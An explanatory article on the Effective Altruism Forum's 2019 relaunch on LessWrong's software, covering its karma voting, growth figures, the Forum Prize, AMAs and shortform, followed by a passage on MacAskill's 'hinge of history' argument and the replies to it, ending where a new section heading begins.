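# The Effective Altruism Forum in 2019

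## What was the EA Forum, and what changed when it moved to LessWrong's software?

The Effective Altruism Forum (the Forum) is a public website where people post essays, research notes and questions about how to do good, and readers comment and vote on them. It serves effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and then act on what they find. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that also organises conferences and supports local EA groups, runs the site. In November 2018 CEA rebuilt the Forum on the new software of LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, and 2019 was the Forum's first full year on that software.

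### Origins

Ryan Carey set up the Forum, which opened in September 2014. According to *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum*, a notice posted on LessWrong that year, Trike Apps built the site from LessWrong's code of the time so that effective altruists would have nested comments, a searchable archive and a voting system like LessWrong's. The 2018 move was therefore from LessWrong's old software to its new software. The notice also predicted that few users would want to discuss the technical side of AI, and that those who did would do so on LessWrong.

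Volunteers ran the site until 2017, when they handed it to CEA because the community had grown so much. Trike Apps continued to host it for free, and volunteers from Rethink Charity continued to help with maintenance. In the comments under CEA's *Changes to the EA Forum*, one user argued that sharing a web address would hurt both the Forum, with its long and sometimes controversial arguments, and CEA's introductory pages for newcomers. Another asked whether CEA would now forbid posts that it thought unhelpful to the movement. Julia Wise, a CEA employee and incoming moderator, answered that readers would sort posts by voting, and that she did not expect people to assume that everything on the Forum was CEA's opinion.

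### Why CEA moved the site

CEA had little choice about the timing, because Trike Apps had confirmed that it would have to stop hosting and maintaining the old software at the end of 2018. Trike Apps also warned that the setup was brittle and would be hard to run on other servers, and CEA's own developers did not know the code well. CEA considered buying ready-made forum software, repairing the old site and writing a new one before choosing LessWrong's new code.

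LessWrong's team had written that code in 2017 because the original LessWrong, a modified copy of Reddit's software, was difficult to maintain. The team had already solved CEA's problem by moving years of posts off a nearly identical old system, and had run the replacement in public for almost a year. They also worked near CEA's developers in Berkeley. CEA acknowledged as a drawback that the software was new and didn't have a large company or many outside programmers behind it.

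CEA also wanted the Forum to become the "main hub for content and discussion in the community", at a time when much of the movement's thinking was on personal blogs or in unpublished notes. Its first goal was to get the best-known writers and researchers to post there, because it expected readers and newcomers to follow them. *Why the EA Forum*, an essay CEA published with the relaunch, compares the site's intended role with the infrastructure of academic science: a place to share ideas, get feedback, search earlier work and learn common standards.

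CEA hoped to switch over by early September 2018. The new site opened on 7 November.

### How the new site worked

The old Forum listed the newest posts first. The new front page used a slightly modified version of the formula from Hacker News, a technology news site, which takes account of upvotes and engagement. Weak posts no longer pushed good ones down the page, and CEA hoped this would make people more willing to post rough work. One reader of *Why the EA Forum* objected that visible downvotes hurt and may discourage people from sharing anything unfinished. Another replied that sorting by date leads to harsher voting, because bad posts stay in view and readers want to discourage more of them.

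Each post or comment has a score called karma, the sum of its votes, which also counts toward its author's karma. The more karma users have, the more their votes count. Under the scale CEA published in 2018, an ordinary vote was worth 1 point from a new user, 2 points from a user with 1,000 karma and 3 points from a user with 25,000. Users could also hold the button down to cast a "strong vote", whose value rose faster: 1 point at zero karma, 3 at 100, 5 at 500, 8 at 5,000, and so on to 16 at 500,000. At the time, no user's strong vote was worth more than 8 points, the equivalent of eight new users' votes.

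CEA foresaw the complaint that this was elitist. It answered that people who had contributed a lot should have more say over standards than someone who had just opened an account, and that the users with the most karma differed widely in their views. One reader worried that LessWrong's karma might be subtly changing what people felt motivated to write, as likes do on Facebook, in which case copying the system would expose both communities to the same damage. The nearest thing to evidence in the discussion was another reader's comparison of two groups that had formed around the blog Slate Star Codex. The blog's comment section seemed leisurely, but good material was slow to find there, while the Reddit group, which has voting, seemed more political. That is one person's impression, and the two groups differed in more than their voting.

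Posts went into one of two main sections. "Frontpage" held posts about the ideas of effective altruism and how to apply them, and "Community" held news from organisations and discussion of the movement itself. CEA separated the two so that newcomers could learn the ideas before encountering the movement's internal business. Posts that fitted both went to Community, which let people discuss ideas on Frontpage without following the movement's affairs. Gertler (2018), in *What's Changing With the New Forum?*, at first described Frontpage posts as useful even to readers who knew only the basic concepts. After a user asked where an AI safety post for readers who already understood machine learning would go, Gertler changed the wording to include advanced work. From December 2018, moderators could also leave a post on its author's personal page, where followers would see it but it would not appear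 on the front page.

The end of the old Forum's minimum karma requirement for posting was a less visible change, but it may have mattered more to writers. The user guide in CEA's *Additional plans for the new EA Forum* (2018) set no minimum for posting, commenting or voting. CEA asked for writing that was accurate, kind and relevant, and told users not to worry much about polish. Users could write under pseudonyms but could not use several accounts to vote on the same material. Moderators could see who had cast which vote, but only to catch fake accounts and mass downvoting.

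On the old site, moderators' main task had been removing spam. CEA wanted moderators to do more on the new one, and considered paying them to write detailed feedback on posts. But the job stayed small. By October 2019 it consisted mainly of sorting posts into sections and approving new accounts, and the team reported that users mostly policed the site through karma.

### What the shared code made possible

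The new Forum ran on a fork of LessWrong's code, a copy that CEA could alter. In a comment on LessWrong's launch announcement, *The new Effective Altruism forum just launched*, the lead developer spoke of "fairly minimal changes". Within a week, a reader complained that the two sites looked almost identical once the logo scrolled out of view.

Because the Forum shared LessWrong's software, CEA could merge in whatever LessWrong built next. The first big addition, in December 2018, was a floating table of contents, which Gertler (2018), in *Forum Update*, called a much-requested feature. It sits to the left of a long post and shows three levels of heading, counting a line of bold text on its own as a heading. The same update let users strike through a comment they no longer endorsed without deleting it.

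Whenever CEA changed only its own copy of the software, a developer had to reconcile that change with each new batch of LessWrong's code. CEA called these differences "the bane of JP's existence", referring to JP Addison, the developer who reconciled them. Addison therefore preferred to write features that LessWrong would also use. For example, he built an option for the Forum that grouped the list of all posts by time period, and LessWrong then adopted it.

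In 2021 the two teams replaced the fork with a single codebase called ForumMagnum. In 2026 the Forum runs on a mixture of that code and a new codebase of its own. By June, CEA had moved the home page, the post pages and a few others to the new codebase, and these pages together accounted for a little over 80% of traffic (Etherington 2026, *EA Forum Update*).

### Staff and smaller features in 2019

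Two people did most of CEA's work on the site in 2019. Aaron Gertler looked after content. He led the moderators, commented on posts, edited drafts for users who asked, helped organisations republish their work on the Forum, and ran the Forum Prize, a monthly cash award. Addison was effectively the only developer, while LessWrong had between two and a half and three and a half. In its review of the year, CEA described 2019 as its first full year of running the Forum. This is true of the relaunched site, but CEA had taken over the Forum itself in 2017.

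Most of that year's smaller features helped readers find things:

- Community Favorites, a list on the home page of highly rated posts that the reader had not yet opened;
- a sidebar that is open by default on the site's main pages, though not on the pages of single posts, added because some users did not know that they could find more to read in the Community section;
- previews that appear when a reader hovers over a link to another Forum post;
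- subscriptions to any post, comment or author, with notices on the site or by email;
- bookmarks, which save posts to a private list;
- pingbacks, an experimental list under each post of the later posts that link to it.

The last three arrived in November, as Gertler (2019) announced in *Forum update*. Shortform, a place for brief, unpolished posts, also began that year.

In a comment on *How we think about the Forum*, the team's October 2019 statement of its plans, a user said that the two main achievements it listed seemed to come straight from LessWrong, and concluded that CEA's developers were not very productive. Addison replied that he had built one of the two himself and had worked on the Forum full time only since May. Before that, he had just kept it up to date with LessWrong.

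### How much activity grew

Posting rose sharply after the relaunch. Excluding posts by CEA staff, Gertler counted 26 in September 2018 and 71 in February 2019. He said two to three new posts a day had been typical in almost every week since November. The average number of comments per post had barely changed, but at least two recent posts had drawn more than 100 comments, over double the highest figure for September.

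Around June 2019, a user extracted yearly totals from the Forum's database. The figures for new accounts are based on each account's status at that time.

| Year | Posts | New accounts that had contributed, karma zero or above | New accounts that had contributed, karma below zero | New accounts with no posts or comments | Banned accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 234 | 336 | 7 | 186 | 1 |
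| 2015 | 460 | 284 | 9 | 538 | 1 |
| 2016 | 296 | 188 | 36 | 540 | 3 |
| 2017 | 285 | 224 | 70 | 617 | 7 |
| 2018 | 442 | 366 | 43 | 746 | 21 |
| 2019, to about June | 433 | 382 | 22 | 652 | 1,750 |

The user warned that the database's counts of posts and comments per account were not perfectly reliable. With that caveat, the totals support Gertler's comparison. At two to three posts a day, the new site would account for roughly 110 to 165 of the posts of 2018, which leaves about 30 a month for the old one, so September 2018 was not an unusually quiet month to start from. The old Forum had been busier in 2015 than in the next two years, so some of the rise was a recovery. But 433 posts in about five months is around 1,000 a year, more than twice the figure for 2015.

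Excluding accounts that moderators banned, presumably mostly spammers, the Forum had 1,056 sign-ups in part of 2019, against 1,155 in all of 2018. The banned accounts explain all of the increase in total sign-ups, from 1,176 in 2018 to 2,806 in part of 2019. The number of new users who contributed and kept their karma at zero or above is more informative about the community. It had reached 382, already more than in all of 2018.

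Gertler thought that the new interface and extra promotion probably explained most of the surge in posts, and he did not take it as a sign that more people cared about effective altruism. CEA's actions around the relaunch support his view. It abolished the karma threshold for posting, urged prominent people to write, began the monthly prizes and asked organisations and bloggers for permission to republish their work. Republished posts raised the count even though they were not new writing. These changes came so close together that the monthly totals cannot show how much each one contributed.

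The available traffic figures can't show whether readership rose along with posts when the new site opened, because none cover the months just before or after the relaunch. A user's write-up of the old site's traffic covers September 2014 to December 2016. Gertler's figure, from around June 2019, is about 3,000 page views a day from about 1,000 users, measured with a counter that CEA had started only a month earlier.

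Later numbers at least rule out a brief burst of curiosity. In the EA Survey, a regular poll of the movement, 20% of respondents were Forum members in 2018 and 30% in 2019, although Forum members are more likely than others to answer it. CEA's *EA Forum engagement doubled in the last year* (2021) reports 727 logged-in visitors in October 2019, 1,140 in October 2020 and 1,954 in October 2021. The October 2019 figure covers a whole month, yet it is smaller than the 1,000 or so users Gertler had reported for a single day that spring. Most of the Forum's audience seems to have read without logging in, and so had no part in the voting that decided what appeared at the top of the page.

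## Did prizes, AMAs and shortform change what people wrote?

In the relaunched Forum's first year, CEA and Forum users tried three ways of getting people to write more, or better. CEA gave monthly prizes for the best posts. Some users held AMAs ("ask me anything" threads), in which one person answers readers' questions. Shortform gave everyone a place for notes too brief or too rough for a full post. Post counts can't be used to separate the effects of these three from those of the relaunch, so most of the evidence is what writers said about their own motives. The one statistical test, which CEA ran in 2021, covers only the prizes.

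### How the Forum Prize worked

CEA wanted posts that were well researched and well organised, and that informed readers instead of just persuading them. As Gertler (2018), in *EA Forum Prize*, explained when he announced the winners for November 2018, the money was an incentive to write such posts, but CEA cared more about showing other users good examples. First prize was $999, second $500 and third $250. (A prize of $1,000 would have complicated the accounting.)

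CEA planned a three-month trial of the prize. At the end of the trial, Gertler (2019) listed three goals in *EA Forum Prize*, the notice for January: to encourage authors to put more time and care into their posts, to provide models in the winning posts, and to give readers too busy to follow the Forum a short selection of its best work.

Almost any post published in the month could win. In January the only exceptions were posts by CEA staff and by the judges. By April, according to CEA's *EA Forum Prize* notice for that month, the judges also excluded posts that only the author had voted for and links to other people's writing with little added. By July CEA had dropped the blanket ban on staff and judges, and excluded only procedural notices from CEA and EA Funds (a group of grant-making funds), bare links, and posts that had gained no karma since publication.

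The first round's seven judges were four moderators and the three users who had the most karma at the relaunch. They abstained on their own and their colleagues' work but otherwise used their own criteria. When Julia Wise left the panel in 2019, she and Gertler asked the users Larks and Khorton to join. Another active user asked how the two had been chosen, and CEA replied that they came from a quick shortlist of six. It added that both had criticised CEA usefully, which would offset any bias towards CEA on a panel where several judges were affiliated with it.

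All three winning entries in the June round came from employees of effective altruist organisations, which started an argument about who the Prize was for. Ozzie Gooen, a user, thought that people writing in their spare time had little chance against them. Gertler replied in the comments on CEA's *EA Forum Prize* notice for June that this was the first month in eight when all the winners had been employees, and that roughly half of the earlier winners had written independently of any job in the movement. He considered a separate category for organisations but found it hard to define, since some researchers lived on small grants and some employees wrote in their own time.

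CEA did make one change that helped amateurs. In July it cut first prize to $750 and used the savings to give five commenters $50 each, which raised the monthly total by $1, to $1,750. CEA hoped to recognise people who contributed ideas without publishing research, and to keep the Prize from becoming a research award. Gertler read every comment and picked the winning ones, though the other judges could veto his choices. He looked for comments that probably nobody else would have written, and ignored karma unless readers had heavily downvoted the comment.

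The method of choosing posts changed in the same month. Until then the judges had used approval voting, in which each judge approved any number of posts and the posts with the most approvals won, with a runoff to settle ties. *EA Forum Prize* (Gertler, 2019) announced that from July each judge would have ten votes to spread over the month's posts, with at most three for any one post. The new method took account of how much judges liked a post as well as how many of them liked it.

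In an invented example with six judges, post A wins if they count approvals and post B wins if they each divide ten votes among the posts. Five judges approve of A, but none would give it more than one vote. Only three approve of B, but each gives it the maximum. The judges give their other votes to posts that do worse than both.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Judge 6 | Judges approving | Total votes |
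|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Post B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Post A wins by five approvals to three under the old method, but post B wins by nine votes to five under the new one. The new method therefore favours a post that a few judges love over one that most judges only like. It also makes ties less likely, because six judges can give a post from 0 to 18 votes, compared with 0 to 6 under approval voting. The first round had ended in a three-way tie for third place.

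From August, judges could carry unused votes into the next month, which let them save votes from a weak month for a strong one. The *EA Forum Prize* notice for August gives the example of a judge who casts seven votes in one month and has 13 in the next.

### Did the Prize work?

Some early testimony suggested that the Prize motivated writers. A winner from December 2018 reported putting in more time and effort in the hope of a prize, and also for the satisfaction of reaching the front page with a lot of karma. One of the judges, who ran the research organisation Rethink Priorities, said the Prize motivated his team and gave it a quick outside opinion on whether its research was valuable.

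By June 2020 CEA was less sure about the Prize. After collecting feedback, Gertler reported in *How should we run the EA Forum Prize?* (2020) that some users found the Prize valuable or motivating, but fewer than he had hoped. The budget was about $20,000 a year, but in 2019 Gertler had estimated that the judges' and administrators' time was worth more than half as much as the prizes themselves, which would bring the total cost to over $30,000.

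When Gertler asked for suggestions, people disagreed about the Prize. Max Carpendale, who had won first prize in April 2019, said the money and reputation had been extremely valuable to him. Richard Ngo, another winner, found the Prize so motivating that he wanted to write for the Forum more than he thought he would endorse on reflection. Marisa Jurczyk said the money had not led her to post more, and that karma was a better social reward. Will Bradshaw said a $750 prize was big enough to put on a CV. One survey respondent, a previous winner, wanted to abolish the Prize as "distracting and unnecessarily divisive".

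These views come from people who chose to answer, so they can't settle how the average writer behaved. Pablo Stafforini proposed testing the Prize's effect by offering prizes only to existing users whose usernames began with the letters A to L, then checking whether their posts improved compared with everyone else's. First letters have little to do with how well people write, so the Prize would probably have caused any clear difference between the two groups. CEA changed the prizes instead. Its *EA Forum Prize* notice for June 2020 lists five winning posts, with awards of $200 to $500, and comment prizes of $75.

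In 2021 CEA tested whether winning a prize led people to post more often. For each prize, it compared the author's average interval between posts in the six months before the announcement with the average in the six months after. It did the same for a control group of posts with more than 50 karma by authors who had never won, giving each post an imaginary announcement date. Winners did not increase their posting frequency relative to the control group.

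Larks, the judge, was surprised that CEA had looked for the effect after the win. He wrote that knowing the Prize existed had led him to put more work into a post, which later won, presumably in part because of that work. Others objected to counting posts at all. One reader argued that winners who felt they had a standard to keep up might write less often but more thoughtfully, which would benefit readers. Another said that while the Prize seemed to be running, it had pushed them to make a post as good as possible, which made them less likely to publish it.

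These objections are strong. Almost everyone who posted on the Forum could hope for a prize, including the authors in CEA's control group, so the comparison could not detect any effect of that hope. It also didn't measure quality. Measuring the interval between posts requires at least two posts, so it works poorly for people who write once or twice a year. The study is still evidence against the idea that winning itself makes people more prolific.

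However, CEA said that telling hesitant people about the Prize had never seemed to make them more likely to post, although some had become more willing after winning or getting other recognition. It guessed that self-doubt held people back more than lack of money did. Gertler added that he had interviewed dozens of users, focusing on people CEA especially wanted to hear from, and surveyed hundreds more. Few of them, he said, gave the Prize as a reason for writing. Self-reports may understate the effect. One commenter had earlier told CEA that the Prize did not motivate them, but now thought this was false and that they had denied it because hoping to win felt arrogant to admit. Another said they had no trouble admitting that hope.

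CEA ended the Prize in autumn 2021. Gertler (2021) wrote in *EA Forum Prize*, the last notice, which covered May to July 2021, that the Prize's impact had been hard to determine but that it did not seem to be a strong incentive for most authors. CEA planned to spend the money on other rewards, such as contests on particular topics and prizes for new authors. CEA's first impression was that a creative writing contest it had launched in September had already attracted much more engagement than the Prize.

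Several readers instead missed the Prize because it had helped them choose what to read. One said it had barely improved her own posts but had definitely led her to read more good ones. Another had already read two of the last five winners before seeing the announcement, and read one and a half more before getting to its comments. Of CEA's three original goals for the Prize, selecting posts for readers therefore has the most direct evidence of success, though that evidence comes from a handful of people. CEA thought its weekly email digest did this better, with about 700 opens a week, well above the total views of an average Prize announcement. The digest was much less selective, and some readers wanted the shorter list.

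### AMAs

On 14 August 2019 William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, invited readers to ask him anything. In MacAskill (2019), *Ask Me Anything!*, he called the thread an experiment and hoped that others would do the same. He opened with a summary of his work, mainly a book for general readers on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Readers could also submit questions through an anonymous form. The thread drew 138 comments.

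Readers asked whether he was happy with how the movement had turned out. He said he was happy with it compared to most would-be social movements, but wished its founders had thought harder about its culture early on, because some outsiders found it unwelcoming and intellectually arrogant. Asked about "hero worship", he agreed that people deferred too much to a few well-known figures. He said he had done so himself until about a year earlier, when he began to assess several important questions on his own and changed his mind about them.

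Another reader asked what Forum users were most likely to be wrong about. MacAskill suggested that they undervalued small, symbolic victories. He gave the example of Henry Spira, an animal rights activist whose campaign against experiments on cats at a New York museum directly helped perhaps a dozen animals, but gave the animal liberation movement its first real win and a lot of momentum. Michael Wiebe replied that people forget the many symbolic actions that had no wider effect.

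In his most consequential answer, MacAskill listed things he had recently changed his mind about. He had once put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century (human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) at about 20%, but now put it below 1%. He also gave less than a 10% chance that, at some point in the next hundred years, AI would make the world economy double in six months or less. He asked readers to treat the list as casual conversation.

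A user called nonn questioned MacAskill's first figure, arguing that to be that confident he had to believe either that general AI would almost certainly not arrive this century or that it would almost certainly go well. MacAskill answered that people have little evidence that they can predict the distant future, so he preferred to extend long-run trends. He therefore expected AI to progress gradually and AI systems to stay narrow, though general-purpose models have since been built. He also thought that developers would make AI safe, because people badly want to avoid dying.

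In a later comment, MacAskill still thought there was less than a 1% chance that something before 2100 would stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. But he thought there was more than a 50% chance of an event by then that would meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation.

The exchange with nonn is the best evidence that an AMA could change what people put in writing. MacAskill stated in one line an estimate that he might otherwise have held back until he could defend it in an essay, then explained his reasoning when a reader asked. He had suggested that more AMAs might help researchers put their views on record and show how widely they differed. In *AMA*, a later thread with the philosopher Toby Ord, a questioner took up a claim from MacAskill's answers that a panel of expert forecasters would come closer to his estimate of the risk than to the higher one typical of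 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

One commenter thought that AMAs set a very high bar, because people had to believe they had something to say that was worth the community's time. Another replied that an introduction like MacAskill's would let uninterested readers move on, so the bar need not be high. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, held an AMA in November 2019. Later AMAs included a group one by the staff of Rethink Priorities and Garfinkel's *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, where he explained why he no longer found some classic arguments about AI risk compelling.

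AMAs continued after 2019. EA Forum's *Ask Me Anything* index lists threads from 2024 with the philosopher Peter Singer and with staff of the funder Open Philanthropy, among others. Most of the people listed are well known or speak for an organisation, as the doubtful commenter might have expected, though one is a donor who had spent ten years earning money to give away. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) announced a variant in which several invited guests discussed users' questions in writing.

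### Shortform

LessWrong made shortform an official feature in July 2019. Users had already improvised it for more than a year by creating a post under their own name and adding thoughts to it as comments. Raemon (2019), in *Shortform Beta Launch*, defined shortform as writing that is short or took little time. He explained that on Facebook he wrote three to five paragraphs and stopped, but LessWrong's blank white page made him feel he was supposed to write a three-page essay, even when three paragraphs would have suited the idea better. He also wanted somewhere to think aloud before he knew whether an idea was any good.

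The new feature automated what users had been doing by hand. When someone submitted their first shortform note, the software created a page for them and posted the note there as a comment. A separate page showed everyone's latest notes, each with its three most recent replies, and the daily list of all posts included the day's top five notes. One reader objected that this was no different from an open thread, a post where anyone can comment on anything. Raemon largely agreed about the mechanics but thought shortform felt different, because writers had a stronger sense of owning a page with their name on it.

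Thanks to the shared code, the Forum had its own beta version of shortform by September. CEA hoped that a simpler writing box would encourage users to explore ideas before they had considered every counterargument, and expected shortform to replace the Forum's occasional open threads. When a user asked about the etiquette of replying on someone else's page, CEA answered that people had so far posted friendly comments and mild disagreement rather than point-by-point criticism, and that this seemed good.

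Shortform was meant to have low visibility, since people may write more freely when fewer readers are watching. But Raemon had admitted at the launch that the improvised version was far too hard to find, and on the Forum the problem persisted for years. In June 2023, CEA's Forum team judged that shortform had been "tucked away, hard to read", and that most users did not understand its name (Hasselblad 2023, *agnestenlund's Quick takes*). The team renamed it "quick takes" and gave it a section on the front page, where users could also write new ones. Authors could still keep a quick take off the front page.

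Given that verdict, shortform probably did little in 2019 to lower the bar for posting, because it could hardly reassure nervous writers who did not know what it was. People were still discussing reluctance to post in March 2024, in a thread titled *Why are you reluctant to write on the EA Forum?* Will Howard expected most of the answers to be about harsh criticism and other downsides of posting. He urged people to think about the benefits too, and about how to make them larger or easier to see.

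## Are we living at the most influential time in history? What did MacAskill argue, and does it hold?

In his August 2019 AMA, MacAskill said he was posting on the Forum to make his thinking public. On 3 September he posted an essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). Many effective altruists believed that the very long-run future matters most and that people alive now are unusually able to shape it. MacAskill accepted the first belief but doubted the second. If he was right, altruists had a reason to save some of their money for a more influential time.

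### Two claims that often go together

MacAskill defined strong longtermism as the view that the value of our actions depends primarily on their effects on the very long-run future. The hinge of history hypothesis is that we are living at the most influential time ever. The philosopher Derek Parfit had written in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". Taking a "time" to be a century, MacAskill had the impression that longtermists generally gave the hypothesis a probability of more than 10%, and that many he knew would put it above 30%.

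MacAskill called one time more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living in the first than in the second, assuming the altruist has to spend it on direct work and cannot invest it. This depends on how much one person can do, so a time when more happens is not necessarily more influential. The 20th century may have mattered more than the 17th, but the 17th had a fifth as many people, so a single altruist might have achieved more in it. Influence also depends on knowledge. Hunter-gatherers could have sped up technological progress more than anyone can today, but they could not have known that this would help the distant future.

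Strong longtermism can be true even if the hinge hypothesis is false. So much is at stake in the long run that even a 0.1% chance of living at the hinge might justify working on it. A time can also be influential enough to act in without being the most influential. And even if people today couldn't affect the distant future directly, they could still invest so that later altruists can act.

MacAskill described two views on which our time would be the most influential in history, or close to it. The first, the Value Lock-In view, is that people will soon invent a technology that lets whoever controls it fix civilisation's values for good. In the best-known version, which he linked to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI reaches human level this century and quickly far surpasses it. Either the AI's goals or those of its controllers then determine everything that follows.

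According to the Time of Perils view, humanity has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid it, and the risk of extinction will become very low if we get through this period. MacAskill pointed out that a high risk today is not enough to make this the most influential time. If the risk will be higher later, that later time may be more influential. If the risk stays high indefinitely, humanity probably has no long future to protect. Altruists today must also be unusually able to reduce the risk.

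### The argument from a low prior

MacAskill's main argument starts from a prior, the probability that someone should give a claim before looking at the specific evidence for it. He supposed that civilisation could last at most a trillion years, until stars stop forming, and had a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. That chance alone gives an expected future of a million centuries:

1,000,000,000,000 years × 0.0001 = 100,000,000 years = 1,000,000 centuries

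If every century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this one is 1 in 1,000,000. MacAskill thought this too low, because the last century is less likely than the first to be the most influential. Spreading the probability over only the first tenth of the centuries gives 1 in 100,000.

How far the evidence should raise that figure depends on the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. MacAskill assumed that people at the hinge would certainly see signs of it, but people in the Reformation or the world wars could have seen such signs too. If just one of the past hundred centuries had strong but misleading signs, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%, and the Bayes factor is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. That raises 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

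Reaching 1 in 10 would take a factor of about 10,000, whereas a randomised trial that just passes the usual test of statistical significance has a factor of around 3. MacAskill doubted that informal arguments about future technology could be thousands of times stronger than the evidence from such a trial.

MacAskill's own estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, though he called it "very made-up and very unstable". An increase by a factor of 100 reaches the low end of this range, but the high end requires a factor of about 1,000. He based this increase on broad facts about our situation, including that we live early in history, on a single planet and during very fast economic growth.

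He also found the hinge hypothesis "fishy", meaning that concluding you live at the most important time ever should make you doubt your reasoning. Similarly, every order of a shuffled pack of cards has the same chance, about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, but only a suspicious one, such as every suit in perfect sequence, makes you doubt that anyone shuffled it. That reasoning could be biased because the present is easier to see than the future, people who want more work on extinction risk have a motive to think that risk is high, and past generations exaggerated the dangers of trains and bicycles.

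One commenter answered with examples of the opposite mistake. Lucretius and Newton both noticed rapid recent progress and concluded that their own times were nothing special. MacAskill replied that such errors would not raise a low probability by much.

### The mistake in the arithmetic

William Kiely, a reader, found an error in how MacAskill had calculated the prior. MacAskill had averaged the possible lengths of the future and then divided one by the average. Kiely said MacAskill should have calculated the prior for each possible length and then averaged those priors.

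One of Kiely's examples shows how much this matters. Suppose that civilisation has a 10% chance of ending this century and otherwise lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. The average is about 900 centuries, so MacAskill's method gives roughly 1 in 900, or 0.11%. But if this century is the last, it is automatically the most influential one left. The correct figure is about 90 times higher:

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 1/1,000) = 10.09%

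MacAskill admitted that he had "messed up this bit". In March 2020 he added a correction to the essay, saying that if civilisation lasts *n* centuries, the prior probability that this century is the most influential is 1/*n*. This follows from the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were drawn at random from everyone who ever lives. He also narrowed the question to whether this is the most influential century *and* an enormous future lies ahead, since longtermists care most about worlds with such a future.

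Kiely had already objected to setting short futures aside. A future might be short because people failed to deal with a danger they could have overcome. Their choices would then have mattered enormously, even though few people came after them. This is a serious problem for the corrected argument, because preventing such failures is the main reason for working on extinction risk.

MacAskill developed the essay into a chapter, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, for a book on Parfit's legacy. The chapter appeared as a working paper in 2020 and in print in 2022. In it, he replaced "hingeyness", his original synonym for influence, with "influentialness" because the old word sounded unserious. He also asked about the most influential people instead of the most influential century. He estimated that if humanity settles 0.1% of the Milky Way's stars, a trillion trillion people may be yet to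 come. The prior probability that we are among the million most influential people is then 1 in a million trillion.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen also disputed this version in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). He pointed out that Parfit's hinge was a period when human survival was uncertain. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Mogensen proposed assuming only that the *expected* future population is enormous, which removes the low prior for the reason Kiely gave. If there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last, the prior is at least ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

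Mogensen's objection rescues the Time of Perils view but barely helps Value Lock-In, because trillions of people could still live after values are locked in. The objection therefore covers only some of the risks longtermists focus on today. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (May 2026), Hutchinson saw a significant shift among longtermists towards risks from AI other than extinction.

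### Should early centuries count for more?

Toby Ord's objection applies to both views. In the comments on the essay, he argued that the prior should fall over time because some events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, prevent later ones. If such an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening in each century, it is more likely to happen first in an early century than in a late one.

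Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* periods without an event, the rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of it happening in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002. Ord preferred a variant, 1/(2*n* + 2), which gives 1 in 4,002. He also thought human lives were a better measure of time than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so he treated the coming century as a twentieth of history, which raised his two estimates to 1 in 20 and 1 in 40.

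Applying the same evidence to each prior shows how much depends on this choice:

| Prior | Starting probability | After a Bayes factor of 3 | After a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, all centuries equal | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.01% |
| MacAskill, first tenth only | 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| Ord's variant, counting centuries | 1 in 4,002 | 0.07% | 2.4% |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 0.15% | 4.8% |
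| Ord's variant, counting lives | 1 in 40 | 7% | 72% |
| Laplace's rule, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 14% | 84% |

MacAskill replied that Ord was answering a different question, because a pivotal event could happen this century even if people today are not the best placed to influence it. He also showed that Laplace's rule fails when applied to the question he was asking. Suppose that only three people will ever live. The rule gives the first a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1, because one of the three must be the most influential.

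Ord answered that he would not use Laplace's rule for every superlative, only where one event rules out later ones or where the total population is radically uncertain. But he conceded that the rule also fits the past poorly, since it gives humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through its first 2,000 centuries without a pivotal event. His more modest claim was that the prior should decline and could not rule out the hinge hypothesis on its own. MacAskill was sympathetic to giving early people more weight but thought Ord's version went too far.

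Ord's modest claim still holds after this exchange. The two men's priors differ by a factor of up to 50,000, and neither had a decisive argument for his own. MacAskill's calculation therefore gives anyone who doesn't already share his prior little reason to reject the hinge hypothesis.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, posted a longer reply on the EA Forum on 3 November 2020. He argued that the surprising thing is how early in history we live. If about a tenth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people in a history with a vast future. Once we accept that we are that early, an influential present is not so strange, because a disaster can kill everyone while humanity lives on one planet, but not once it has spread across distant stars. Shlegeris thought that if being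 so early still seems too unlikely, we should suspect that the future is short or that we live in a simulation.

MacAskill agreed that our early position justified a very large increase from the prior. But he thought it strange to put almost all the weight on those two explanations, since we might also lack the knowledge or the right values to use our position well.

Gregory Lewis, another Forum user, objected to this reply. One of the priors in the chapter was 1 in 100 million, yet MacAskill's central estimate was around 0.1%, which requires a Bayes factor of about 100,000. If informal evidence, such as the fact that we live on one planet, could justify an update that large, Lewis asked, why couldn't informal arguments about particular dangers justify the further factor of only about 110 needed to reach 10%? MacAskill made minor edits to the chapter in response. A later post, *Some initial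 thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, still called it unfortunate that he did not really give numbers for his prior or his final estimate.

### The argument from growing knowledge

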